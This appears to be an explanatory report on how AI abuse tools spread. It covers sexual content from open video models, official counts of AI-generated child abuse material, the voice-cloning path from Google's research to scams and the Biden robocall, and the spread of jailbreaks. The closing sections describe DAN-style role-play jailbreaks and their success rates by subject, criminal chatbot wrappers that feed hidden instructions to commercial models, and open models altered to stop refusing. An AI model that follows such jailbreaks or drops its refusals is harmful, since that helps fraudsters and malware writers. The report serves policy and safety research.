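A few families clearly dominate. Wan, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Stable Video Diffusion, from Stability AI, together accounted for 86% of the sexual results on Reddit, and Wan alone accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai. There is weaker evidence that people choose these four families especially for sexual content. Only Wan has a larger share of sexual results than of results overall in every count, and the difference is slight among Civitai's videos because people there use Wan for nearly everything.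 LTX-Video has a larger share of sexual results in just one of the three counts, and it accounts for almost none of the sexual results on Reddit.

Search results are also a rough measure. Two of the other families are called Mochi and Cosmos, ordinary words that will appear in unrelated posts, and any such posts in the results would distort every family's percentage.

Kamachee and colleagues used sexual content in general as a proxy for sexual images of real people who did not consent, because searching for the abusive material itself raises legal and ethical problems. They acknowledge that some AI-generated sexual videos are cartoons, though none of the ten model families seemed especially popular for those. A larger problem may be that realistic sexual videos can show people who don't exist. If users prefer one model for invented people and another for real ones, the proxy would identify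 the wrong model.

The percentages cover only models with open weights, so they can't show whether abusers prefer open models to closed ones. Kamachee and colleagues ran the Reddit search separately for Grok's video model, which accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussions. That was in November 2025, a month before the wave of undressing requests on X, so a closed model whose owner permitted sexual content already had a sizeable audience. The video study only partly supports the earlier comparison because it includes no equivalent of DALL-E 2.

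None of the ten developers reported testing what their video model could do after other people had fine-tuned it, although much of the misuse involves fine-tuned versions. Developers had made the same omission in 2022.

### What the official counts include

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) publishes one of the two most widely quoted sets of figures on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It runs the CyberTipline, to which American technology companies must report suspected cases. According to its *Generative AI (GAI)*, NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Kamachee and colleagues cite the increase from 2023 to 2024 as part of the surge that followed the release of Stable Diffusion.

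The reports cover chats and other activity as well as AI-generated images, as NCMEC's *The work never stops* explains, so their total is not a count of those images. Most of the 2025 total came from a single company.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
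| Users who made or possessed AI-generated material | More than 7,000 |
| Users who tried to make it with an uploaded file and a written request | More than 30,000 |
| Users who applied AI to existing abuse material, with no written request in the report | More than 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but too little information to classify | More than 133,000 |

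For about six months, the public, including newspapers and politicians, misread NCMEC's figure of 485,000 reports for the first half of 2025 as evidence of a surge in AI-generated images. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that about 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon and none of Amazon's concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had been checking its training data against a database of known abuse images, with a deliberately loose threshold that produced many false matches. Companies ticked the reporting form's single "Generative AI" box for different reasons. In a Bloomberg interview republished in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), an NCMEC official said that Amazon's reports contained "very little to almost no information".

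Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in reports of AI-generated material. The full-year figures suggest this was slightly too strong. Without Amazon's scans, the categories in the table still add up to about 330,000 reports, and NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes more than 182,000 of them to offenders who possessed, made or tried to make such material. These figures can't safely be compared with the 67,000 reports of 2024, because nobody has published the same breakdown for that year. NCMEC's staff have also classified images and videos directly, and identified more than 158,000 as AI-generated over the three years to December 2025. That count is a better measure of the amount of material, though it covers only what companies and the public sent in.

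The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, counts images and videos that its own analysts have assessed. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 for 2025 and says that AI-generated material is still a small proportion of everything the analysts deal with. How fast it is growing depends a great deal on the unit:

| IWF's measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
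| Reports containing AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | About 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | About 265 times as many |
| Images alone | About 7,030 | About 4,590 | −35% |

The first row comes from IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The 14% rise comes from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), and the approximate figures are calculated from it by subtraction. A report can contain any number of files, so a few large collections may change the totals considerably.

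The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, which *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) describes as 40% more than in all of 2025. But 2025 was a low year for still images, and the half-year figure is below the total for 2024. If the second half of 2026 is similar, the full-year total would still be a record.

These figures don't include which model an offender used, so we can't tell from them how much of the growth is due to open weights. Counts of victims are much smaller but give more detail about who the targets are. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders targeted with AI-generated material, and in many of those cases the offender was someone in the child's life. In Britain, children and young people can ask the Report Remove service to block sexual images of themselves. CADE Project's *Reports of fake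 sexual images involving children rise in the UK* reports that 420 of the requests in the first half of 2026 concerned images that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software, and many children presumably never find out about a fake or never report it.

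## How did voice cloning reach pranksters and fraudsters?

Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to generate new speech in that person's voice. Hobbyists have had free software for it since June 2019, about a year after Google researchers published the method behind it. Over the next few years, they mostly used it to make cartoon characters talk and famous singers perform other people's songs. The best-documented early abuse came through a company, ElevenLabs, which opened its voice-cloning website to the public in January 2023. Within a week, 4chan users were sharing hateful clips in celebrities' voices.

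It is much harder to find out how fraudsters got hold of the technology. Many people have reported scam calls in a relative's voice, but they seldom have a recording. Usually nobody learns which program made the voice, or whether a program made it at all.

### Google's three-part cloner

Systems that could speak in several people's voices usually needed tens of minutes of recordings from each person. In *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) described one that needed about five seconds of speech and no transcript. They worked at Google, and one intended use was restoring a natural voice to people who had lost theirs. Their system consists of three separately trained neural networks.

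The first is a speaker encoder, E, which turns a recording into a vector, in this case a list of 256 numbers that describes the voice. It computes a vector for each short stretch of the recording, averages them and scales the result to a length of 1. The similarity of two voices with vectors u and v is then

similarity = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u₂₅₆v₂₅₆

The similarity score is 1 when two vectors are identical and falls as they differ more. Training raises the score for recordings of the same person and lowers it for recordings of different people. Since people say different things in different recordings, the vector learned this way describes the voice more than the words. Banks that check callers by voice have to solve the same problem, so Google's cloner grew out of a technique for confirming who is speaking.

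The second network, the synthesiser, S, takes a text and the vector and produces a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each band of frequencies is from moment to moment. A spectrogram leaves out some of the information in a sound wave. The third network, the vocoder, V, fills in the rest and produces the sound:

speech = V(S(text, E(recording)))

A user can clone someone else's voice just by changing the recording, without any further training. Face-swap programs had to train a new decoder for each target.

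Training the networks separately also made it easier to find data. The encoder has to learn from many voices, but the recordings can be noisy and don't need transcripts. Google used 36 million recordings from 18,000 people. The synthesiser needs clean speech with transcripts, but recordings of about 1,200 people from a public audiobook collection were enough.

Jia and colleagues asked listeners to rate the results from 1 to 5. In one of their two tests, cloned speech of people who were not in the system's training data scored 4.20 for naturalness, against 4.49 for real recordings. For similarity, a clone paired with a recording of the real person scored 3.28, compared with 4.67 for two real recordings of one person and 2.25 for recordings of two different people of the same sex. The clones therefore sounded natural, but their similarity score was slightly less than halfway between the scores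 for different people and for the same person. Part of the gap probably came from accents, because the encoder was trained on American speakers and most of the people in that test were British.

The researchers warned that people could use such a system to impersonate others without their consent. They also reported checking that its voices were easy to distinguish from real ones, but that check applied only to their 2018 system.

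### A student's version

Google's team published samples but no code. Jemine, a master's student at the University of Liège in Belgium, decided to rebuild the system. He wrote in his thesis, *Real-time Voice Cloning* (2019), that he knew of no public version as of May 2019. He defended the thesis at the end of June.

He had a lot of help. He thought the Google paper contained little innovation, since it combined three earlier Google methods, and volunteers had already put open versions of those methods online. He thanked three GitHub users for their code and Quan Wang, one of the Google paper's co-authors, for answering questions about the research.

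Jemine wanted people to clone voices on "consumer hardware with little data, time and effort", so he also built a graphical interface for users who had not studied the method. He planned both the code and the interface from the start, whereas the first code and the first easy program for face swapping came from different people, 24 days apart.

Jemine thought his tool cloned voices reasonably well, but not as well as methods that use longer recordings. An early prototype copied most voices, but its output had background noise and it failed on some uncommon voices. He ran out of time to train the final vocoder before handing in his thesis. His repository still has more than 50,000 stars on GitHub, about as many as Faceswap.

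Google's decision not to release its code may have delayed a public version by up to a year, though preventing misuse may not have been the reason. The company had trained the encoder on private recordings from its voice search, so it may also have been concerned about privacy or competition.

### Cartoon characters and cover songs

In March 2020, a developer known only as 15, who had begun the work as a student at MIT, opened a free website called 15.ai. Users typed a line and picked a fictional character to speak it. The name refers to the developer's statement that 15 seconds of recordings were enough to clone a voice. Some of the data came from volunteers on 4chan's My Little Pony board, who had trimmed, cleaned and transcribed thousands of lines from the cartoon and labelled each with its emotion. Their purpose was far more innocent than that of the people who made facesets on MrDeepFakes,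 but the work was similar.

By May 2020, 15.ai had served more than 4.2 million audio files, and in 2021 jokes and sketches made with it spread widely on TikTok and YouTube. Anyone could use the hosted service, but they could only choose from a list of characters. Users couldn't upload recordings of other people, which ruled out most fraud and most harassment of private people, though voice actors worried about their livelihoods. In January 2022 the developer used the site's logs to show that Voiceverse, whose parent company Lovo sells voice cloning, had passed off 15.ai's voices as its own technology. The site went offline in September 2022 over copyright.

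Tortoise, an open model from 2022, could imitate a person from a few short clips and was not limited to a fixed list of characters. James Betker, an engineer, trained it on his own graphics cards and released the weights, along with a program for detecting its output. The model was very slow, which is how it got its name.

For music, hobbyists needed a different kind of program, because text-to-speech software can't easily follow a melody. So-vits-svc (2022) and Retrieval-based Voice Conversion, or RVC (2023), start from a recording of someone other than the target singing or speaking. One network reduces the recording to the sounds of the words, and another step measures the pitch. A generator trained on the target's recordings then produces the same words in the target's voice, with the same timing and tune. RVC also looks up similar sounds in the target's recordings and mixes them in,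 which removes more traces of the original singer. It can convert a person's voice while they are talking, too.

Each target needs its own model, and in 2023 people traded these models in groups on Discord, a chat service, much as Civitai's users traded adapters. The largest group had more than 100,000 members by that summer, when the American record companies' trade association went to court to identify some of the people sharing files there.

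The so-vits-svc developers wrote that they intended it to make fictional characters sing, not for anything involving real people. Users mostly ignored this. The best-known imitation of the period was "Heart on My Sleeve", an anonymous musician's April 2023 song that imitated the voices of Drake and the Weeknd. Streaming services removed it after millions of plays.

Not all of this counts as abuse. A cartoon pony reciting a film speech harms hardly anyone. A fake Drake song raises questions about consent and money, but the people sharing it generally knew it was fake. Voice cloning becomes abuse when someone uses a voice to deceive, or to humiliate the person it belongs to. These programs could be used for both, and no one seems to have counted how often they were.

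### Six days at ElevenLabs

The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs released a public test version of its software on 23 January 2023, according to Gizmodo. To clone a voice, a user needed an account and a clean recording at least a minute long. On 29 January, 4chan users posted a collection of clips. In one, a voice like the actress Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*. In another, a voice like the commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

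Cox, who broke the story for Motherboard, found that some of the clips were harmless and others were violent, racist or transphobic. A news report preserved by the AI Incident Database also mentions memes and erotica. Cox's evidence that the clips came from ElevenLabs was a 4chan post containing many of them and a link to the test version. ElevenLabs didn't confirm that any particular clip came from its software, but it announced the next day that it was seeing more and more misuse of voice cloning.

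ElevenLabs said it could trace any recording to the user who made it, and it asked the public for ideas. International Business Times quoted three of the company's own: ask for payment details or identity documents, make users submit a sample of the voice reading a set text, or close the cloning feature and check each request by hand. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023) reports that by 1 February the company had chosen milder measures. It stopped free users from creating custom voices, promised a tool to detect AI-generated speech, and said it would ban accounts that people reported for harmful content.

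A small fee probably deters many pranksters, who would rather not link a bank card to a joke. It is a much smaller obstacle to a fraudster who expects to make thousands of dollars and may have a stolen card.

### The Biden robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of residents received an automated call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, told NBC News that the political consultant Steve Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording. Carpenter said he made it with ElevenLabs in less than 20 minutes, at a cost of $1.

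On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone calls, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers therefore need people's consent before playing them a cloned voice. The ruling came quickly and made enforcement easier against marketers and campaigns, which have known addresses and legal advisers, but it was less useful against fraudsters, who were already breaking the law.

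Senator Margaret Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), writing to voice-cloning companies, noted that Kramer faced criminal charges and a $6 million fine from the FCC. The FCC imposed the fine under a separate law, which bans falsifying the number a call appears to come from, so it could have done the same if a human impressionist had voiced the calls. The telephone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of every charge of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

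Four months after the robocall, Huo (2024) reported in *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* that some of the most popular tools would still imitate political leaders.

### How vendors check consent

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests consumer products, tried six voice cloning services for *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025. It concluded that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The details below come from IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) and from NBC Miami.

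| Service | Check on the speaker's consent | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick a box or make a similar declaration | $5 |
| Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | Tick a box or make a similar declaration | Free |
| Resemble AI | Record the voice live, although testers could play a recording from a computer | $1 |
| Descript | Record the speaker reading a consent statement | Free |

ElevenLabs itself had suggested having customers read a set text in January 2023, but two years later they could still clone a voice by ticking a box. Descript's check was the best of the six, but NBC Miami noted that somebody could fake the consent statement with a clone from another service. Four of the other five services would make that clone for anyone who ticked a box, so Descript's protection depended partly on its competitors' checks. Four of the six would also have had trouble identifying an abuser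 because, according to Claburn, they required only a name and an email address to open an account.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes a newer test that covers only Speechify. By July 2026 the service was asking users to read a script aloud before cloning a voice. The testers found that it accepted a recording of any other words, and that they could skip the script by uploading a file. They cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had it repeat the New Hampshire message word for word. They also got the service to read several known scam scripts. The cheapest plan with cloning cost $19 a month, billed annually.

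The federation wrote this with law students to persuade regulators to act, so it had no reason to look for Speechify's good points. But its tests are simple enough for anyone to repeat, and the results agree with those of earlier tests. According to the Joint Economic Committee's letters, the news outlet Proof looked at eight services in 2024 and found that most made little or no attempt to establish consent.

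The companies may stop more abuse than such tests show. ElevenLabs, for instance, forbids customers to clone the voices of public figures on its "no-go voices" list. Hassan asked the company how many attempts it had detected and how many had succeeded. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how many casual abusers give up, even though they know a determined tester can get through.

### How often does anyone prove that a voice was cloned?

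Telephone fraudsters were pretending to be grandchildren in trouble long before they could clone a voice. In *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025), Brookman told a Senate committee that they used to roughly imitate a young relative. Many people believed them because the line was often poor, the supposed grandchild was crying, and the story left no time to think. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that people are also poor at recognising cloned voices, which helps fraudsters. A victim's impression of the voice, however certain, is therefore weak evidence of whether it was cloned.

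One of the best-known American accounts comes from Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), he heard what sounded like his son, in tears, saying he was in jail after a car accident involving a pregnant woman. A man claiming to be the son's lawyer then asked for money, but Schildhorn's son called before he could send it. Schildhorn was sure he had recognized the voice, and he may well be right, but his account can't establish how the caller produced it.

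Court cases don't necessarily confirm that callers used voice cloning. Hassan's letters describe a New York man who went to prison for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. Victims said the callers had used AI to copy a relative's voice. His sentence establishes the theft, but the evidence for cloning is still what the victims heard. Police in New Hampshire's Merrimack County investigated dozens of similar reports in 2024, and the use of AI was only alleged in those too. At least two people there believed the callers, and one paid $5,000.

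In the two most famous business cases, the claim that a voice was cloned rests on the word of an insurer in one and investigators in the other. A manager at a British energy company sent more than $240,000 abroad in 2019 after a call in what he took to be his boss's voice. The company's insurer dated the call to March, three months before Jemine's thesis defence, so if the voice was cloned, the fraudsters probably used other software. In 2020 a bank manager in Hong Kong authorised $35 million in transfers after a call that investigators attributed to a cloned voice.

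Thousands of people heard the Biden call, recordings of it survive, and a man said he had made it. Scam calls rarely leave any of this evidence.

### The official figures

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first edition to include totals for crime involving AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The breakdown of those losses gives a very different picture from the story of a cloned grandchild that news reports often use to illustrate the total.

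| Type of crime | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | All reported losses | Share mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632.0 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19.5 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance scams | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $7.1 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
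| All types | $893.3 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for most of the losses. Fraudsters use AI to hold thousands of written conversations and to make fake videos of celebrities recommending a scheme, some with imitated voices. The FBI puts losses to "distress" scams, in which a relative seems to call for help, at just over $5 million. Even if every one of those calls used a cloned voice, they would account for 0.6% of the losses linked to AI and about 0.02% of all reported losses. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier, can also involve a cloned voice, but the FBI doesn't separate those cases from cases involving fake emails.

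The true figures could be much higher, because many people never report fraud and, as the FBI notes, many investment victims don't realise AI was involved. They could also be lower, because a complainant who has read about voice cloning may mistake an ordinary impostor for a voice clone. The FBI attaches the "AI Related" label to complaints for tracking purposes, in addition to another crime type, and the label doesn't mean that anyone has examined a recording.

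Campaigners often quote a larger number. In its complaint about Speechify, the Consumer Federation of America cites the Federal Trade Commission's figure of $3.5 billion in losses to impostor scams in 2025. That figure covers all kinds of impostors, most of whom may not have needed a cloned voice. Hassan quotes Deloitte's forecast of up to $40 billion in American fraud losses from generative AI by 2027, which also covers faked documents and videos.

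Voice cloning has reached fraudsters, but official records don't yet establish that it is widely used in family-emergency scams. Parents who thought they heard a child in danger told reporters they were terrified, including some who lost no money.

### Hobbyist tools or cheap services?

When anyone has identified the tool, it has usually been a commercial one. Carpenter said he made the Biden clone with ElevenLabs, and the 4chan clips were probably made with it too. In a 2023 report on criminals' use of voice cloning, the security company Recorded Future named ElevenLabs as one of the most popular platforms and argued that such services let people with little skill do things they otherwise couldn't. Fraudsters have little reason to install RVC when they can get a convincing clone from a website for a few dollars.

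The known cases are biased toward commercial services, though. A company keeps accounts, payment records and logs, which give investigators some chance of linking a recording to it. A program on a criminal's own computer leaves no such records, so professional gangs have good reason to prefer one. If they do, the software behind their calls would go unidentified.

The software a fraudster needs also depends on the kind of call. A robocall needs only a recording, as does the first part of a family-emergency scam, in which the "son" sobs a few sentences before his "lawyer" takes over. A service that reads typed text aloud is enough for both. A long conversation needs a program that converts the caller's speech as he talks, as RVC does. Security researchers at NCC Group, whom Hassan quotes, reported in September 2025 that people with limited skills and money could obtain the equipment for this.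 Hobbyist software may therefore become more important as fraudsters attempt longer calls.

Cheap services seem to explain the abuse up to 2024 better than free programs do. Free programs had been available since 2019, but the public scandals came only after a good cloner appeared on a website. Quality and ease of access improved together, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, conceded to Claburn that open-source cloning software complicates matters, but thought it still worthwhile to press American companies to do better. She seems right, because a proper consent check would hinder a casual user who wants to imitate a colleague, even though it wouldn't stop a capable gang.

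### Models that companies withheld

Some companies decided not to release their voice-cloning models to the public. In January 2023 Microsoft described VALL-E, which was trained on 60,000 hours of speech and could imitate a voice from a three-second sample. Microsoft warned of impersonation and released neither code nor weights. Volunteers wrote code for it within weeks, but they still had to pay for the training. In March 2024, two months after the Biden robocall, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which needed a 15-second sample. OpenAI gave access only to a small group of partners, and a year later it still hadn't opened the tool to the public.

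| Withheld system | Announced | Open system that did a similar job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's three-part cloner | June 2018 | Jemine's version, June 2019 | 12 months |
| VALL-E X, Microsoft's multilingual successor to VALL-E | March 2023 | Volunteers' trained version, August 2023 | 5 months |
| Voice Engine | March 2024 | XTTS, from the start-up Coqui, autumn 2023 | None, since the open model came first |

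Withholding the models was less futile than these gaps suggest. An open system that does a similar job isn't necessarily as good, and Jemine was frank about how far his fell short. A year with only a noisy copy is less useful to a fraudster or prankster than a year with Google's own model. Because OpenAI was well known and had an enormous number of customers, its caution also limited how widely cloning was offered, whatever hobbyists could already download.

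The quickest way around a withheld model was to use another company's product. ElevenLabs opened its website 18 days after Microsoft's researchers posted the VALL-E paper, too soon to have copied their system, so it must have been developing its own for much longer. Microsoft withheld VALL-E, but by the end of that month 4chan's users had ElevenLabs' cloner, which was good enough for what they wanted.

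## How did jailbreak prompts and unrestricted chatbots become shared kits?

A jailbreak is text that gets a chatbot to answer a request its maker trained it to refuse. People were sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT within about two weeks of its release on 30 November 2022. Newcomers could use them without writing any code, by pasting the text into the public chatbot OpenAI had already built. Two other kinds of jailbreak kit followed in the spring of 2023. Sellers on criminal forums advertised unrestricted chatbots, and hobbyists published more and more open-weight models that would not refuse.

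Many people have used these kits, but it is hard to tell how many have done harm with them. Text from a chatbot usually harms nobody until the user does something with it, such as sending a fraudulent email, and the recipient can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it. A fake nude, by contrast, can hurt the person in it as soon as someone shares it.

### DAN and its successors

A chatbot runs on a language model, which learns from a huge amount of text to predict how a passage will continue. A model with only this training will continue almost any text, including a request for malware. Companies therefore train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to refuse some requests. This refusal is a learned tendency, and an unusually framed request may not trigger it.

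ChatGPT's users started looking for jailbreak prompts immediately. Willison (2022) was already treating the search as a pastime in *A new AI game* by 4 December. The most famous jailbreak, DAN (short for "do anything now"), appeared on Reddit in mid-December and asked the chatbot to play a character without the usual rules. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits the user who posted a guide on 15 December, while Slashdot credits a different user.

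That second user, an electrical engineering student, told Business Insider that he wrote his version in about an hour. He had seen others making "evil" versions of ChatGPT and wanted a neutral one, partly because he thought the restrictions blocked things they shouldn't. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, he and other early users asked it who killed President Kennedy and when machines would become too clever to control, and got it to answer a question about torture. Most of this was play or provocation. OpenAI tried to stop DAN from working, and users responded by writing new versions.

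The first systematic study of these prompts, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), was published eight months after DAN appeared. *Do Anything Now* notes that researchers' automatic methods for writing jailbreaks often start from prompts that internet users had already shared. Willison had been writing since September 2022 about the underlying weakness, which lets people attack a language model by giving it the right text. The people who turned that weakness into something a beginner could use didn't need a paper to work from.

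### Who shared the prompts

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, including Reddit groups, Discord servers and websites, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, based mainly on users' labels. They came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one, but 28 accounts kept improving and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer chatbots. MrDeepFakes had a similar mix of many occasional posters and a few people who did most of the work.

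Most jailbreaks didn't last long. Researchers grouped similar prompts into 131 families. About nine-tenths of these had fewer than nine prompts and circulated for 42 days on average, while the larger families lasted 208 days and spread to seven sources. Some Discord users asked others not to post their prompts publicly, in case the companies noticed. One family took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites.

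Until August 2023, most of the jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord. From September, more than three-quarters came from websites that collect prompts. Some of these sites also let users combine a jailbreak with a language model and publish the result as a chatbot that visitors could use without copying a prompt. The figures probably exaggerate the shift a little, because a website with a "jailbreak" tag is easier to search thoroughly than a chat server.

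### How well the prompts worked

To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted. They put every question to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, both on its own and with each of 55 jailbreaks from the largest families. An attempt counted as a success if the model answered the question. The table gives some of the results for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

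| Subject | Answered without a jailbreak | Answered with a jailbreak (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% |
| Pornography | 76.7% | 83.8% |
| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| All 13 subjects | 41.0% | 68.5% |

The overall averages understate how much the jailbreaks helped a would-be criminal. GPT-3.5 already answered most questions about law and lobbying, so jailbreaks helped little there and sometimes hindered. On fraud, they raised the answer rate from almost zero to nearly two-thirds. The best single prompt worked 99.8% of the time across all subjects.

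OpenAI's June 2023 update made almost no difference, but the one on 6 November cut the jailbreak prompts' average success rate to 10.3% and the best prompt's to 47.7%. The new version answered about as many questions as before when they were asked without a jailbreak, but it refused to do simple sums when they came with an old one. The researchers therefore suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves.

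This repair reached every user of the new version at once, so someone who had copied a prompt from a website in the summer would have found that it no longer worked. It did much less to stop persistent users. Shen and colleagues raised the top success rate to 85.7% by slightly rewording the best prompts, and three prompts from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged.

All of this concerns models that are now long out of date. People still use prompts to get around newer chatbots' refusals, as members of the Telegram channel about Grok did with Grok's limits on images, but nobody can infer today's success rates from those of 2023.

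### WormGPT and the paid services

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, searched nine criminal marketplaces and forums for services built on language models. Among 13,353 listings dated between November 2022 and October 2023, they found 25 that advertised such services. The 25 listings came from 11 sellers and covered 14 services, mostly for writing malware, fraudulent emails or fake websites. The first of them appeared on 12 April 2023. Prices went up to $199 a month.

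The best known was WormGPT, whose seller promoted it in the summer of 2023 as a version of ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff". It ran on GPT-J, a free open model from 2021. The security company SlashNext tested it by having it write a fraudulent business email, and called the result remarkably persuasive. WormGPT's Telegram channel gained more than 5,000 subscribers in a week, according to Dutta's *WormGPT* (2023).

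Far fewer people paid. The seller, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told Krebs on Security (2023) that he had roughly 200 customers, which is about 4% of the subscribers. Lin and colleagues traced two of the service's cryptocurrency addresses and found 84 payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September, though other addresses may have received more. Customers were paying mainly for packaging, since the seller admitted that WormGPT was no different from "any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks", though he thought its data gave it an advantage.

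By then he was blocking requests about ransomware and financial crime and calling the service "uncensored, not blackhat", but he was still telling forum users that it would write malware that antivirus programs would miss. SOCRadar, a security company, reports that he closed it on 8 August after more than a hundred news outlets covered it. Payments continued for another five weeks, so some later buyers may have received nothing.

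Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never got access, and forum users complained of similar experiences with WormGPT. Some sellers may have suspected that the buyers were researchers, as one seller who refused to deal with them apparently did. But the websites promised to send access automatically after payment, so fraud is the likelier explanation.

The researchers obtained nine services, two of them as free samples. Several relied on OpenAI's models, using either jailbreak prompts or older versions that refused less. Some, including DarkGPT and EscapeGPT, produced malicious code that ran and that common scanners missed. But the sellers had little control over their products. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, probably for ordinary commercial reasons, three services stopped working. By March, only four of the nine were still available.

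The WormGPT name stayed in use after the original product ended. Information Security Buzz describes a version from October 2024, by a different seller, with about 7,500 subscribers on Telegram. Another version followed in February 2025. Red Hot Cyber's *“Jailbreak as a Service” is Coming* (2025) explains that this one was a wrapper that passed customers' requests to xAI's Grok model along with hidden instructions.

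### What the threat reports add

Recent company reports suggest that most sellers still work this way. Xanthorox, a newer service, is advertised as a private, self-hosted AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. But Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox relied on jailbroken commercial models. Google says it disables the accounts and projects of people it links to malicious activity. Rapid7, a security company, thinks most criminal AI services are jailbreaks, wrappers or altered open models, sold with subscriptions and customer support.

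Criminals also exchange advice for free. Sophos, another security company, has seen experienced users post prompt templates and lessons learned on underground channels. Since January 2026 it has noticed more offers to hire specialists who can use AI for others, similar to the trade in commissions on MrDeepFakes. These offers suggest that a jailbreak alone is of limited use to an unskilled criminal.

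Official bodies and laboratories regard the problem as serious but publish few figures on it. Europol, the European Union's police agency, still considers the dark web an important hub for malicious language models, according to Piracy Monitor's *Europol*. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a shift to "industrial-scale" use of generative models by attackers. That may well be right, but attackers include state agencies and professional gangs with skilled staff, and their activity is not evidence of mass misuse.

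### Models altered to stop refusing

Someone with a model's weights can change the model once and share a version that rarely refuses, instead of using a jailbreak prompt each time. Hobbyists first did this mainly by fine-tuning, often on examples with every refusal removed. In 2024, researchers published a method that takes less compute and needs no further training. Hobbyists soon wrote scripts for it, following a published paper as they had with face swapping.

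Three studies have counted such models on Hugging Face, but they counted different things.

| Study | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues (2025), models up to March 2025 | Models without effective refusals, including some whose makers never added any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj, models up to September 2025 | Models whose names or descriptions contained certain words, such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" | 8,608 |
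| 10a Labs, January 2024 to March 2026 | Original altered models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs, same period | Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |

The first count comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used each model's description, its training data and the models it came from to infer whether it would refuse requests. About three-quarters of the models counted are compressed copies, and the most downloaded (almost 20 million downloads) is an unaltered release from the French company Mistral. Even if the total is too broad, the growth is real, with 42 new models found in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025.

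Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 altered models and found that they complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered ones. The models he counted had about 43 million downloads between them, though one popular model from Alibaba had 38 million on its own. Hugging Face counts a new download whenever someone runs a model on a fresh machine, so these figures can't show how many people used the models.

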